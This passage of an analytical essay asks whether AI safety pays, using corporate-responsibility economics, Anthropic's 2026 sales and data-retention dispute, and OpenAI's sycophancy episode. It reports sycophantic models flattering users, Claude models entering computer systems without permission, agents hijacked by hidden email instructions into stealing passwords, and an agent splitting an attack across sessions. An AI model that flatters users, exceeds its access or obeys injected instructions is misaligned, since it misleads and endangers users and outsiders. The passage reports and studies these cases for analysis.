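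Timing is even less informative when companies change slowly. A well-run company will probably be both responsible and profitable this year and next. Its responsibility this year will therefore predict its profit next year, whether or not it causes that profit.

### Looking for an outside push

A better approach is to find something that changes how responsible companies are but has no other connection to their profits. Economists call this an instrument. If the companies it makes more responsible also become more profitable, responsibility probably caused the increase in profit.

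*A New Approach for Addressing Endogeneity Issues* (2020) used two instruments to study charitable giving by 2,853 Chinese companies from 2008 to 2015. One was the share of women on a company's board, on the theory that female directors favour giving but don't directly affect profit. The other was whether a major earthquake had struck China that year. Companies that gave more still had a higher return on assets when these instruments were used. A separate test suggested that giving and profit each predicted the other.

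Both instruments are doubtful. A company that appoints more women to its board may also be better managed in other ways, and an earthquake can affect profits by closing factories or creating demand for building materials. Two of the three earthquake years, 2008 and 2010, were also years of financial crisis and recovery. The researchers chose earthquakes because they expected companies to give more in those years, but they estimated that companies gave less once other factors were held constant.

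Another method uses a company's history as the instrument, and Velte's review covers 131 studies that did this. He found indications that responsibility raises both return on assets and market value relative to assets. But a company's history is a good instrument only if it affects today's profit solely through today's responsibility. A reputation built over ten years, or a habit of careful management, would violate that condition. Publication bias may also affect the papers Velte reviewed.

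### The cutoff method

The most convincing studies use a rule with a sharp cutoff. For example, a scholarship might go to every student who scores at least 70 in an exam. Students who score 70 are almost the same as those who score 69, so if they later earn noticeably more, the scholarship is the likely reason. In this method, called a regression discontinuity design, researchers fit one line to the results of people below the cutoff and another to the results of those above it, then measure the jump between the lines at the cutoff. The method works only if people can't choose which side of the cutoff they land on, and its findings apply only to cases near the cutoff.

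*Does Corporate Social Responsibility Lead to Superior Financial Performance?* (Flammer, 2015) applied the method to votes at companies' annual meetings. Shareholders in American companies can propose and vote on measures such as reducing emissions or adopting a policy against discrimination. A company where such a proposal wins 51 percent of the vote should be much like one where it wins 49 percent, but it is more likely to act on the proposal, even though these votes are usually only advisory.

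Flammer found that share prices rose when a shareholder proposal on corporate responsibility narrowly passed, compared with when one narrowly failed. Companies that passed one later had better accounting results, faster sales growth and higher output per worker. This is the strongest evidence in the literature that responsibility can cause profit. However, close votes are unusual, and what works for a company whose shareholders are evenly divided may not work for others.

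Part of the gain may come at rivals' expense. *Peer Effects of Corporate Social Responsibility* (Cao, Liang and Zhan, 2016) used the same kind of close vote to study the company's competitors. When a proposal narrowly passed, competitors' shares did worse than when one narrowly failed, which fits Tsoy's argument that safer companies take customers from the rest. Competitors also had higher responsibility scores the following year, especially where competition was strong. This is the closest result in the CSR literature to the race to the top that Anthropic hopes for, although a higher score does not always mean better conduct.

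### India's spending law

India's Companies Act of 2013 gave researchers a different kind of cutoff. It told large enough companies to spend at least 2 percent of their average profit over the previous three years on social causes, such as education, health and the environment. The rule covered companies with a net profit of at least 50 million rupees (about $830,000), or with high enough sales or net worth. A company that earned 51 million rupees therefore had to comply, while a similar one that earned 49 million usually did not.

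Manchiraju and Rajgopal combined this profit cutoff with an event study, comparing abnormal returns around news of the law for companies just above and just below the cutoff. They estimated that the law reduced the share prices of affected companies by 4.1 percent on average. *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility* (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2016) estimates a fall of 2.6 to 3.3 percent, using a more flexible way of fitting the lines. *Investors are unwilling to pay for corporate social responsibility activities* (Parinduri and Paul, 2015) estimates a fall of 2 to 5 percent.

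If companies got nothing back from spending 2 percent of their profit every year, as the law required, their shares should have lost about 2 percent of their value. All three estimates are at least that large, so investors apparently expected the spending to bring little or no extra profit. The rest of the fall may reflect the cost of compliance, since each company also had to set up a board committee and write and publish a policy. For a company earning $830,000 a year, the required spending was about $17,000, and a 4.1 percent fall is equivalent to losing $34,000 every year. Directors' time and paperwork could quite plausibly cost the other $17,000. Tax may also explain part of the gap. The law counted profit before tax, so if the spending wasn't deductible and the tax rate was 30 percent, it would take about 2.9 percent of the profit left for shareholders.

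The size of the fall is uncertain. Dharmapala and Khanna found a fall only on August 6, 2010, when the government first announced the rule and investors expected it to be strictly compulsory. The government later softened the rule to let companies that spent less explain why, and share prices showed no clear reaction on later dates. The comparison would also understate the effect if companies just below the cutoff could grow past it within a year or two, because their shares should then have fallen too.

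Companies that advertised heavily were an exception. Manchiraju and Rajgopal found that the law did not reduce their value, and Dharmapala and Khanna found the loss concentrated among companies that advertised little. This exception supports the conditional view, because companies that advertise usually sell to the public, who can notice good works and reward them.

The law also led those of India's 100 largest companies that had been spending more than 2 percent to cut back towards that level, although companies below it spent more and total spending rose. Rajgopal and Tantri later found that the law reduced voluntary spending by 33 percent, according to a research brief from Columbia Business School (2022). They think spending above the minimum used to show that a company was unusually good, but lost much of that value once everyone had to spend. An Indian executive quoted by Columbia Business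 School similarly recalled that charitable giving "used to be a big reputation builder for us".

### How both results can be true

| | American shareholder votes | India's spending law |
|---|---|---|
| Who wanted the change | About half of the company's voting shareholders | The government, for every company above the cutoff |
| What it required | A change suggested for that particular company | 2 percent of profit, spent outside the company's normal business |
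| Companies near the cutoff | Those with evenly divided shareholders | Those earning about $830,000 a year |
| Effect on share prices | Rose | Fell by roughly 2 to 5 percent |

Suppose a company could fund three safety projects that cost $1 million each and would bring in $3 million, $1.5 million and $400,000. It should fund only the first two. If its managers had been too cautious to fund the second, a shareholder vote that persuaded them to fund it would make the company $500,000 richer. A law that forced the company to fund the third as well would make it $600,000 poorer. Both effects could occur in the same company, so the Indian result doesn't contradict Flammer's.

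The Indian law also excluded spending a company would have done in the normal course of business. A food company could count a school it built, but not a cleaner kitchen that kept its customers from falling ill, so investors were unlikely to welcome the law's spending requirement. A similar rule for AI developers would exclude most of the safety work that improves the product and count only work with little commercial value.

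Manchiraju and Rajgopal take their result as evidence that companies left to themselves already choose the level of responsibility that is best for their shareholders. But if that were true everywhere, the proposals Flammer studied would not have raised share prices. Managers of large American companies may have been missing opportunities, unlike managers of small Indian ones.

None of these studies measured the social return. A law that takes 4 percent of a company's value may still be worthwhile if the money does enough good.

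### Crises and material issues

Responsibility might pay off mainly in bad times, when suppliers, lenders and customers have to decide whom to trust. Lins, Servaes and Tamayo (2017), in *Social capital, trust, and firm performance*, found that during the 2008–09 financial crisis, the shares of highly responsible companies returned four to seven percentage points more than those of less responsible ones. The responsible companies were also more profitable, grew their sales faster and borrowed more. An earlier version of the paper, *Social Capital, Trust, and Firm Performance during the Financial Crisis*, reported no difference in returns before or after the crisis. Good management alone can't easily explain that pattern, because it should also help in ordinary years.

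In *ESG did not immunize stocks during the COVID-19 crisis*, Demers, Hendrikse and colleagues (2021) found that high ESG scores did not protect companies when share prices collapsed at the start of the pandemic in 2020, although many commentators again claimed that they had. Once the researchers accounted for each company's industry, risk, finances and investment in intangible assets such as research, ESG scores no longer helped to explain returns. In a summary for the European Accounting Association, *ESG fails to immunize stocks against the COVID-19 market crash*, they estimated that ESG accounted for only about 1 percent of returns during the crisis. Companies with healthy finances and a record of innovation had done better, and some of them also happened to have high ESG scores.

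The two findings may both be right, because the 2008 crisis began with a loss of trust in banks and the 2020 one with a virus. Some unmeasured strength may instead have protected responsible companies in 2008. Two crises are too few to tell which explanation is correct. A developer that hopes its safety record will protect it after a major AI accident can take some encouragement from 2008, since such an accident would also damage trust.

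In *Corporate Sustainability: First Evidence on Materiality* (2016), Khan, Serafeim and Yoon separated issues that are "material" to an industry, meaning likely to affect its companies' finances, from those that are not. Fuel use, for example, is material to an airline but not to a bank. Companies with good ratings on material issues had higher share returns than companies with poor ones, but companies with good ratings on other issues did not. This is close to the conditional view, and to Porter and Kramer's advice to choose problems that overlap with the business.

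Berchicci and King re-examined that result in *Corporate Sustainability: A Model Uncertainty Analysis of Materiality* (2022). They could reproduce the original estimate, but the advantage usually vanished when they tried many other reasonable choices in the analysis, and they concluded that it was probably a statistical accident. The distinction between material and other issues may still be sound, but the original result is weak support for it. The evidence from India's heavy advertisers is stronger because the law, rather than the companies, decided who had to spend more.

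### Applying these methods to AI

Most of this research can't be repeated on frontier AI companies because there are too few of them. A researcher would need about 1,600 companies to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.07. With the five frontier developers, only a correlation above 0.88 would be statistically significant, and one unusual company could produce or eliminate that correlation.

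Comparing the same developer at different times doesn't solve the problem, because frontier developers have sold AI models for only a few years and have grown very quickly. When a company doubles in size every year, its spending on safety, lawyers and office supplies will rise almost in step with its revenue. Anthropic's rapid growth therefore can't show whether its safety spending contributed to that growth or resulted from it.

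Slack resources are an especially likely explanation in AI. Investors have given frontier developers enormous sums, mainly because they expect AI to become more capable, and a developer with plenty of money can afford more safety research. The experience of companies in the internet boom suggests that some of this spending would disappear if the funding did. If developers cut safety budgets during a downturn while customers and regulators behaved as before, that would be good evidence for this explanation.

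Cutoffs in AI rules give researchers little chance to compare similar developers with and without extra safety duties. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and its developer then has extra safety duties. Few developers are close to that line at any time, and a developer can plan its training to stay below it. Shareholder votes are also unpromising, because a similar comparison would need proposals that narrowly pass or fail. The founders of Alphabet and Meta hold shares with extra votes, so proposals they oppose rarely come close to passing.

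A developer could run an experiment by giving a randomly chosen group of business customers a model with stricter safeguards, then comparing their usage and contract renewals with those of other customers. This would measure how much the safeguards raised or lowered sales over a few months. It would miss any effect on recruitment or regulators' goodwill, as well as the value of avoiding a rare disaster, and the developer would have little reason to publish an unflattering result.

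## Whether businesses choose and pay for safer AI

People who argue that safety sells usually point to Anthropic. Its revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. PitchBook (2026), which sells research to investors, estimated in June that businesses supplied 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue. Amodei told Fortune that businesses value trust and reliability. If he is right, some of that growth could be due to Anthropic's safety work.

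Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 47 percent more than in the second quarter, when revenue had grown by 144 percent (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Growth rates usually fall as a company gets bigger, but the increase in dollars also shrank, from $6.8 billion to about $5.4 billion. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts.

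Most of the money probably came from new customers. PitchBook put Anthropic's net revenue retention at 140 percent, meaning that the previous year's customers, including those who left, were spending 40 percent more in total. At that rate, Anthropic's $1.4 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2025 would have grown to about $2 billion a year later. Even at PitchBook's upper estimate of 170 percent, it would have grown to only $2.4 billion, and newer customers would have supplied the other $14.6 billion. PitchBook was guessing, because Anthropic had not yet published its accounts. If the guess is roughly right, the important question is why so many businesses chose Claude in the first place.

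Anthropic said in its October 2026 prospectus that its "safety-focused positioning" may attract customers, and warned that a lapse could therefore damage its business. The warning applies only if customers chose Anthropic for safety, and it doesn't include an estimate of how many did. Companies also include such warnings to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst's forecast of how an AI agent's failure could hurt investors similarly includes "damage to enterprise trust".

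### Other explanations for the growth

Claude's skill at writing code may explain much of the growth. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, caught on in large companies because it can reason through the many steps of a software project, according to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, estimated in mid-2025 that Claude had 42 percent of the business market for AI coding, twice OpenAI's share.

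Office work other than coding brings in much less revenue per person. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reports that people who use Claude's business subscription for non-coding work bring in less than $75 a month on average. A company would need more than 110 such users to spend $100,000 in a year, yet 11,900 customers have passed that amount.

Alignment research has contributed to Claude's coding skill, so customers who buy Claude to write code may be paying for some safety work without thinking of it that way.

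Anthropic also focused on businesses early, after OpenAI had taken the lead among consumers. Business customers pay more than individuals, and many already use the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services that sell Claude. A company in that position would have grown quickly when businesses began spending heavily on AI, even if no customer had asked about safety.

When an AI company can't serve everyone who wants its product, its revenue depends on how many chips it can get. Forrester notes that Anthropic limited how much customers could use its models, which frustrated many of them. Suppose a company can serve 100 customers and 130 want to buy. It will still have 100 customers if a safety scandal drives away 20 of the 130, or if a safety success attracts 20 more.

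The slowdown has just as many possible causes. Mowshowitz mentions customers' dislike of several recent Claude models, OpenAI's impressive Astra, a possible seasonal dip and Anthropic's rules on keeping customers' data. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan, but without them growth would still have been only about 52 percent. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had got into real computer systems without permission, which may have worried some buyers.

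Anthropic weakened its safety policy in February 2026, and its revenue more than doubled in the second quarter. If customers were paying for its safety promises, weakening one should have hurt sales. Perhaps customers didn't care about the change or never heard of it. But Anthropic was also in the news that February for refusing to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which may have impressed some buyers. However, Anthropic told investors that the dispute might lead customers to delay or cancel purchases, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

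### What buyers say and what they buy

Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*. The finding comes from Ramp, a corporate card company that tracks its own customers' purchases, and those records don't show why businesses chose Anthropic. Anthropic's largest source of revenue is selling access to its models by the amount of text processed, with no minimum commitment, according to the investment firm InterCapital. Buyers can therefore respond to new concerns about safety, price or quality within weeks, unless switching requires rebuilding their software.

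The best survey evidence that businesses care about safety comes from *2024: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, a Menlo Ventures survey of 600 people who choose technology for American companies. Asked what motivated a change of model, 46 percent chose security and safety, 44 percent price, 42 percent performance and 41 percent new capabilities.

That result is weaker than it looks. With 600 answers, each figure could be off by about four percentage points by chance, so the four reasons are nearly tied. "Security and safety" is also a broad answer. A bank might choose it because it worries about leaks of its own data or because it worries about helping terrorists build weapons, and only the second concern is about harm to outsiders. Finally, Menlo Ventures is an investor in Anthropic, so it profits if people believe that businesses want what Anthropic sells.

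Menlo Ventures surveyed 150 technical leaders in 2025 and concluded that performance drove their choices more than price did. Only 11 percent had changed supplier in the previous year, while 66 percent had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. Most buyers were therefore taking the next model from a company they already used, not comparing rival developers' safety records every few months.

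By 2026 cost had become a bigger worry. Bain, a consulting firm that advises businesses on AI, surveyed nearly 1,000 companies, and 40 percent said that AI had saved them less than 10 percent of their costs. One consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. Forrester, which also sells advice to technology buyers, found that some organisations had cut back on Claude Code because of the bills. A company trying to halve its AI spending is unlikely to pay extra for protections that mostly benefit other people.

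A choice experiment could measure more directly what safety is worth to buyers. Researchers show people pairs of invented products that differ in price and features, then estimate from their choices how much each feature matters. Suppose each extra dollar per million words lowers a model's estimated appeal to buyers by 0.5 points, and an independent safety audit raises it by 0.4 points. Buyers would then pay up to 80 cents more per million words for an audited model (0.4 divided by 0.5). Testing several safeguards this way would show which ones buyers value, although people often spend more freely when the money is imaginary.

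Erlei and colleagues' experiment didn't ask people to pay for safety, and none of them were buying for a company.

### When monitoring conflicted with privacy

A 2026 dispute over customer data shows more clearly what business customers will and won't accept. Many law firms, banks and hospitals buy AI under "zero data retention" agreements, which require the provider to delete their prompts and the model's answers after processing them. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, it began keeping this material for at least 30 days. It could keep flagged material for up to two years, according to *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns* (Hale, 2026).

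Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* points out that the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements. The rule applied wherever customers bought the model. Anthropic told customers that the change affected only organisations with such agreements. Older Claude models kept their previous terms.

Anthropic wanted the data to catch misuse that no single request reveals. An attacker might use one account to get an explanation of a piece of software, another to test it for weaknesses and a third to write code that exploits them. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in one operation against about 50 organisations, an AI agent gave parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen passwords from one session to the next.

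Linking a user's requests can combine weak clues into strong evidence. Suppose one user in a million is an attacker, and each step of an attack is three times as common among attackers as among everyone else. Someone who takes one such step has about a 3 in a million chance of being an attacker. If the steps are independent clues, someone who takes twelve of them has about a 35 percent chance. A system that deletes each request after checking it cannot combine the twelve clues.

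This monitoring protects customers as well as outsiders. Some of the misuse Anthropic had seen involved passwords stolen from its business customers, and an early warning would help those customers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that businesses generally understood why the company wanted the data, but many still found the rule hard to accept, especially in regulated industries. For example, a law firm that has promised to keep a client's documents confidential can't break that promise just because its AI supplier has a good reason to store them.

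Microsoft sells Fable through its own cloud service but restricted its employees' use of the model. Kanchwala reports in *Microsoft Tells Employees To Avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* that the restriction covered internal use of GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, and that other Claude models with zero data retention stayed available. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that financial, healthcare and legal companies had been unable to adopt the new models.

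The lost sales are hard to estimate because they depend on what each bank used instead of Fable. If a bank stayed with an older Claude model, Anthropic lost only the extra the bank would have spent on Fable, but if it moved to OpenAI, Anthropic lost the whole account. The risk of banks moving to OpenAI grew in August, when OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, a system for monitoring its most capable models without keeping customers' prompts and answers.

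### How Anthropic changed the safeguard

At the start of September, less than three months after introducing the rule, Anthropic announced a replacement called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. It had consulted more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. The new system works as follows:

1. The customer stores its prompts and the model's answers in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys.
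2. Automated systems examine a moving window of this material for signs of serious misuse, such as work on cyber or biological weapons.
3. If they find a suspicious pattern, they create a report that contains none of the prompts or answers.
4. The customer's own security staff read the report and investigate.

No Anthropic employee reads the conversations, and Anthropic doesn't train models on them. On Amazon's Bedrock service and Google's cloud, the provider runs the monitoring, so the data never leave its systems. Anthropic opened the system to eligible customers as a public test in late November, though Microsoft's cloud service did not yet support it.

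Privacy advocates may still object. Shortly before the announcement, Popular AI (2026) argued in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* that moving a compulsory copy is different from not making one. A hacker could still steal a copy held in the customer's account, or a court could demand it. But for many buyers, control seems to have been the main issue. The head of security at Wells Fargo praised the system because the bank's logs would stay in an environment it managed, under its own keys. Anthropic chose which endorsements to publish, so they show what satisfied customers liked but can't show how many customers were satisfied.

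The new system also helps with security for customers, who had mostly seen the safeguard as a burden. It warns them when an AI agent misbehaves without being told to, for example by breaking into an internal database to finish a task. Businesses had told Anthropic that they wanted help monitoring agents.

Yet Anthropic doesn't charge for it. Customers pay only their cloud provider for storing and moving the data, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Anthropic may have doubted that customers would pay, or it may have expected to recover the cost by selling more of its most expensive models. Either way, this is better evidence that a badly designed safeguard can lose sales than that customers will pay extra for a good one.

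The new design may also protect outsiders less well, because the customer now investigates suspicious patterns that Anthropic's staff could once investigate. This works if the culprit is a thief with a stolen password, whom the customer wants to catch, but not if the customer's own managers are responsible. Large banks are unlikely to be planning cyberattacks, so the risk may be small if Anthropic chooses eligible customers carefully.

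Until the system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable with zero retention for their own internal work. *Covered Models*, Anthropic's policy page for these models, extends this temporary exemption to Fable 5.2, released on November 9. Filters still check requests as they arrive, and Anthropic can withdraw the exemption if someone misuses it. But for these customers, Anthropic gave up the monitoring across sessions that it had called necessary in June. It weakened protection for several months to keep their business, and competition helped produce a design that customers could accept.

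### Cheap models with weaker safeguards

Many American companies have chosen models from developers with no particular reputation for safety. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that startups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, easy to customise and good enough for the work. Their examples included Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, published by The Record. The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years.

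*Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025), by the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones and found large differences in safety. When researchers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8 percent.

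The researchers also tested whether outsiders could take control of an AI agent, for example by hiding instructions in an email it had to read. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow the hidden instructions as agents built on leading American models. In simulations, the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole the user's passwords.

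On the conditional view, buyers will ignore the first weakness because it mainly endangers strangers, but they should care about the second because it endangers the buyers themselves. Companies might still choose a model with the second weakness because they don't know about it, or because they use the model only for tasks where a hijacked agent could do little damage. They can also add their own filters, so testing the model alone is a poor way to judge the safety of the finished product.

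These tests are more than a year old, and newer Chinese models may do better or worse. The Commerce Department promotes American industry, and the House chairs want Congress to support American open models, so neither is neutral. But the gap is so large that bias is unlikely to explain all of it.

A company may choose a cheap open-weight model for safety reasons, because it can run the model on its own computers and never has to send confidential data to the developer. A hospital that rejected Fable because of the 30-day rule could reasonably regard a Chinese model on its own servers as the safer option for its patients' records, even if that model is much easier to misuse and so puts other people at greater risk.

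Cheaper competitors put careful developers under pressure even when buyers would like to be loyal. Matt Rogers, who runs the food-waste company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential and, frankly, escalating". He thought some open models were just as good. If he's right, a developer can recover the cost of its safeguards only from customers who value them or who need abilities that the cheap models lack. Revenue from Anthropic's lead in coding may therefore be funding safety work that its customers wouldn't buy separately.

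### Isolating the effect of safety

The best comparison would keep the model the same and change only the safeguards. Fable is a version of Mythos with added safeguards, but Anthropic sells Mythos only to approved organisations, so the difference in sales mostly reflects who is allowed to buy Mythos.

The data-retention rule offers a better test, because it affected some customers and left others alone. Researchers with Anthropic's sales records could compare the two groups before and after June 9. Suppose average monthly spending per customer, in thousands of dollars, changed as follows:

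| | May | August | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers with zero-retention agreements | 100 | 120 | +20 |
| Other business customers | 100 | 150 | +50 |

If both groups would otherwise have grown equally fast, the rule cost Anthropic $30,000 a month per affected customer. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Banks and hospitals may adopt new technology more slowly than other businesses, so the researchers would first need to check that the two groups grew at the same pace before June. They could then check whether the gap closed after the September exemption. The result would measure the cost of storing data in a way that customers disliked, but not how much customers value being safer.

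To measure that value, a cloud company could offer the same open-weight model in three versions: one with no added safeguards, one with protection against hijacked agents, and one with a filter that stops users from planning cyberattacks. It would randomly vary each version's price across customers and record what they bought. Since the model would be the same in each version, neither coding ability nor the developer's reputation could explain the choices. If the conditional view is right, customers will pay extra for the protection against hijacking, provided they can see that it works, but little or nothing extra for the filter.

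## Whether individual users reward safety

A bank can test an AI model for weeks before buying it, but someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with their sister usually judges it by whether the answer sounds right. Developers that sell to individuals therefore learn what their customers want mainly from ratings and return visits, and both can rise while a chatbot is harming its users.

Chatbot users may prefer the less safe product, in which case a developer loses customers by protecting them, even if the protection costs nothing to provide. That would be worse for safety than the market Akerlof described, where buyers failed to reward quality because they couldn't see it.

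In early 2023, OpenAI hired a company to begin tracking how often people used ChatGPT, a decision that was controversial among its staff (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, their New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that by April 2025, the rate at which people came back each day or week had become an important measure of success. An OpenAI spokesperson said that return visits show ChatGPT is useful. They often do, but counting them doesn't distinguish people who come back for good answers from people who come back for approval.

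The value of those visits depends on how the company charges. A subscriber who pays $20 a month brings in no extra revenue by chatting for longer and costs more to serve, so the company gains only if the extra chatting makes that person more likely to renew. If the chatbot carries adverts, every extra conversation can earn money.

### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that when the company trains a model by reinforcement learning, it scores the answers with several "reward signals", which cover such things as accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer. For an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It later concluded that this and several other changes had together weakened its main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

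Suppose the main training signal scores a blunt answer 8 and a flattering one 6, while users rate them 5 and 9. If user ratings make up 20 percent of the total, the blunt answer scores higher, by 7.4 to 6.6. At 40 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.8, and training will push the model towards flattery although nobody asked for it.

The results of OpenAI's automated tests looked good, but none of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy, researchers' term for telling people what they want to hear. The company then gave a few candidate versions to small groups of users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. Some expert testers thought HH felt slightly off, and the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said it was too prone to prolonging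 conversations and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI went with the users' preference despite these concerns.

The new version reached everyone by Friday, April 25. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI called the release "the wrong call" and promised to let such problems block future releases even when user tests look good.

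The revolt shows that users can punish a developer for flattery when it is absurd enough. It is weaker evidence that they punish flattery in general, because ordinary users who tried HH had liked it, and the complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal customers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also admitted that the last couple of updates had been too flattering. Those updates included the March version, which users had not forced OpenAI to withdraw and which OpenAI had just restored.

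### When ChatGPT became safer

Heavy use of a chatbot is weak evidence that it is good for the user. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 other people for a month. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so this doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them. But a company that measures satisfaction by return visits will count these people among its most satisfied customers.

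In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which flattered users less and pushed back against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford University compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. Some users found GPT-5 cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. After protests, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. The protesters may have missed GPT-4o's writing style or been used to its habits, so their protests don't show that they wanted its unsafe behavior.

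The people most at risk are too few to affect a company's averages. OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a test on 100,000 users, that would be 70 people. If a more flattering version of the chatbot raised the share of users who return each day from 50 to 51 percent, 1,000 more people would return. Even if all 70 vulnerable users quit, the company would still gain 930 daily users.

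That October, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange". He told staff that OpenAI faced more competitive pressure than ever and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year. That month, Altman said that OpenAI had reduced the serious mental health problems, so ChatGPT could be friendlier again. Customers can now choose its personality.

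Turley's message shows what managers believed, which is enough to influence their decisions, but not how many users the safer model lost. Between August 2025 and February 2026, ChatGPT's share of use among the seven leading chatbot apps in the United States fell from 57 to 42 percent, while Google's Gemini rose from 13 to 25 percent, according to Apptopia data published in Digiday. The fall began around the time GPT-5 came out, but Gemini also benefits from being built into Android phones. ChatGPT still grew, and in May 2026 it became the fastest app ever to reach a billion monthly users, according to Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026).

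### Experiments on flattery

An experiment can separate the effect of flattery from everything else that changes when a company releases a new model. The most thorough comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in Science. They first measured how common flattery is by giving 11 leading models thousands of requests for advice and descriptions of bad behaviour. The models approved of the user's actions 49 percent more often than people did. Some requests came from a Reddit forum where strangers judge who is at fault in a dispute. When the forum had blamed the writer, the models took the writer's side 51 percent of the time.

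They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute and read an AI reply that either approved of their conduct or criticised it. In the third, 800 people each recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. Each person was randomly assigned a version of GPT-4o instructed either to approve or to disapprove of their actions.

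| Compared with people who got the critical AI | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 43–62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or put things right | 21–28% lower | 10% lower |

The flattering model made participants less willing to repair a relationship, but they rated its answers 9 to 15 percent higher for quality and trusted it more. Those who discussed a real conflict were also 13 percent more inclined to use it again for similar questions.

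Participants mostly didn't notice the flattery. An earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), reports that people described the flattering model as objective or fair about as often as they did the critical one. This may be why a model that flatters more mildly can stay in service, while HH lasted only a few days.

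The experiments probably exaggerate how much a developer would lose by making its model honest. The researchers compared a flattering model with one that called the user's conduct unreasonable and morally unacceptable, and few people would choose to go back to the second. A tactful model that pointed out the other person's side might have done much better, but the experiments didn't include one. The researchers found neutral answers hard to test because participants often took them as approval. They also measured participants' stated intentions right after one session, before anyone could discover that the advice had been bad.

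Cheng and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the market alone is unlikely to solve the problem. Their results fit Sharma and colleagues' finding that people sometimes prefer flattery to the truth.

### The move to Claude in early 2026

The best evidence that users do reward safety comes from the end of February 2026, when OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon just after Anthropic had refused the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Americans removed the ChatGPT app from their phones almost four times as often on Saturday, February 28, as on the day before, according to estimates from the data company Sensor Tower reported in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). One-star reviews of ChatGPT rose by 775 percent in a day. Claude reached first place in Apple's American app store, up from 124th a month earlier.

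Some of the new users paid, and Claude's revenue from in-app subscriptions in the US rose 28 percent on Friday and another 25 percent on Saturday.

These percentages make the shift look larger than it was because ChatGPT had about 60 times as many mobile users as Claude. If just 1 percent of them had moved, Claude's audience would have grown by 60 percent. The number of Americans using ChatGPT fell by 13 percent that Saturday, but some of that drop may be normal for a weekend. Its worldwide daily users rose by 3 percent on Monday. QuitGPT, a campaign to boycott ChatGPT, claimed 2.5 million signatures, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*. Even if every signature came from an active user, that would be about 0.25 percent of the billion people who used the app in May.

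### Whether the shift lasted

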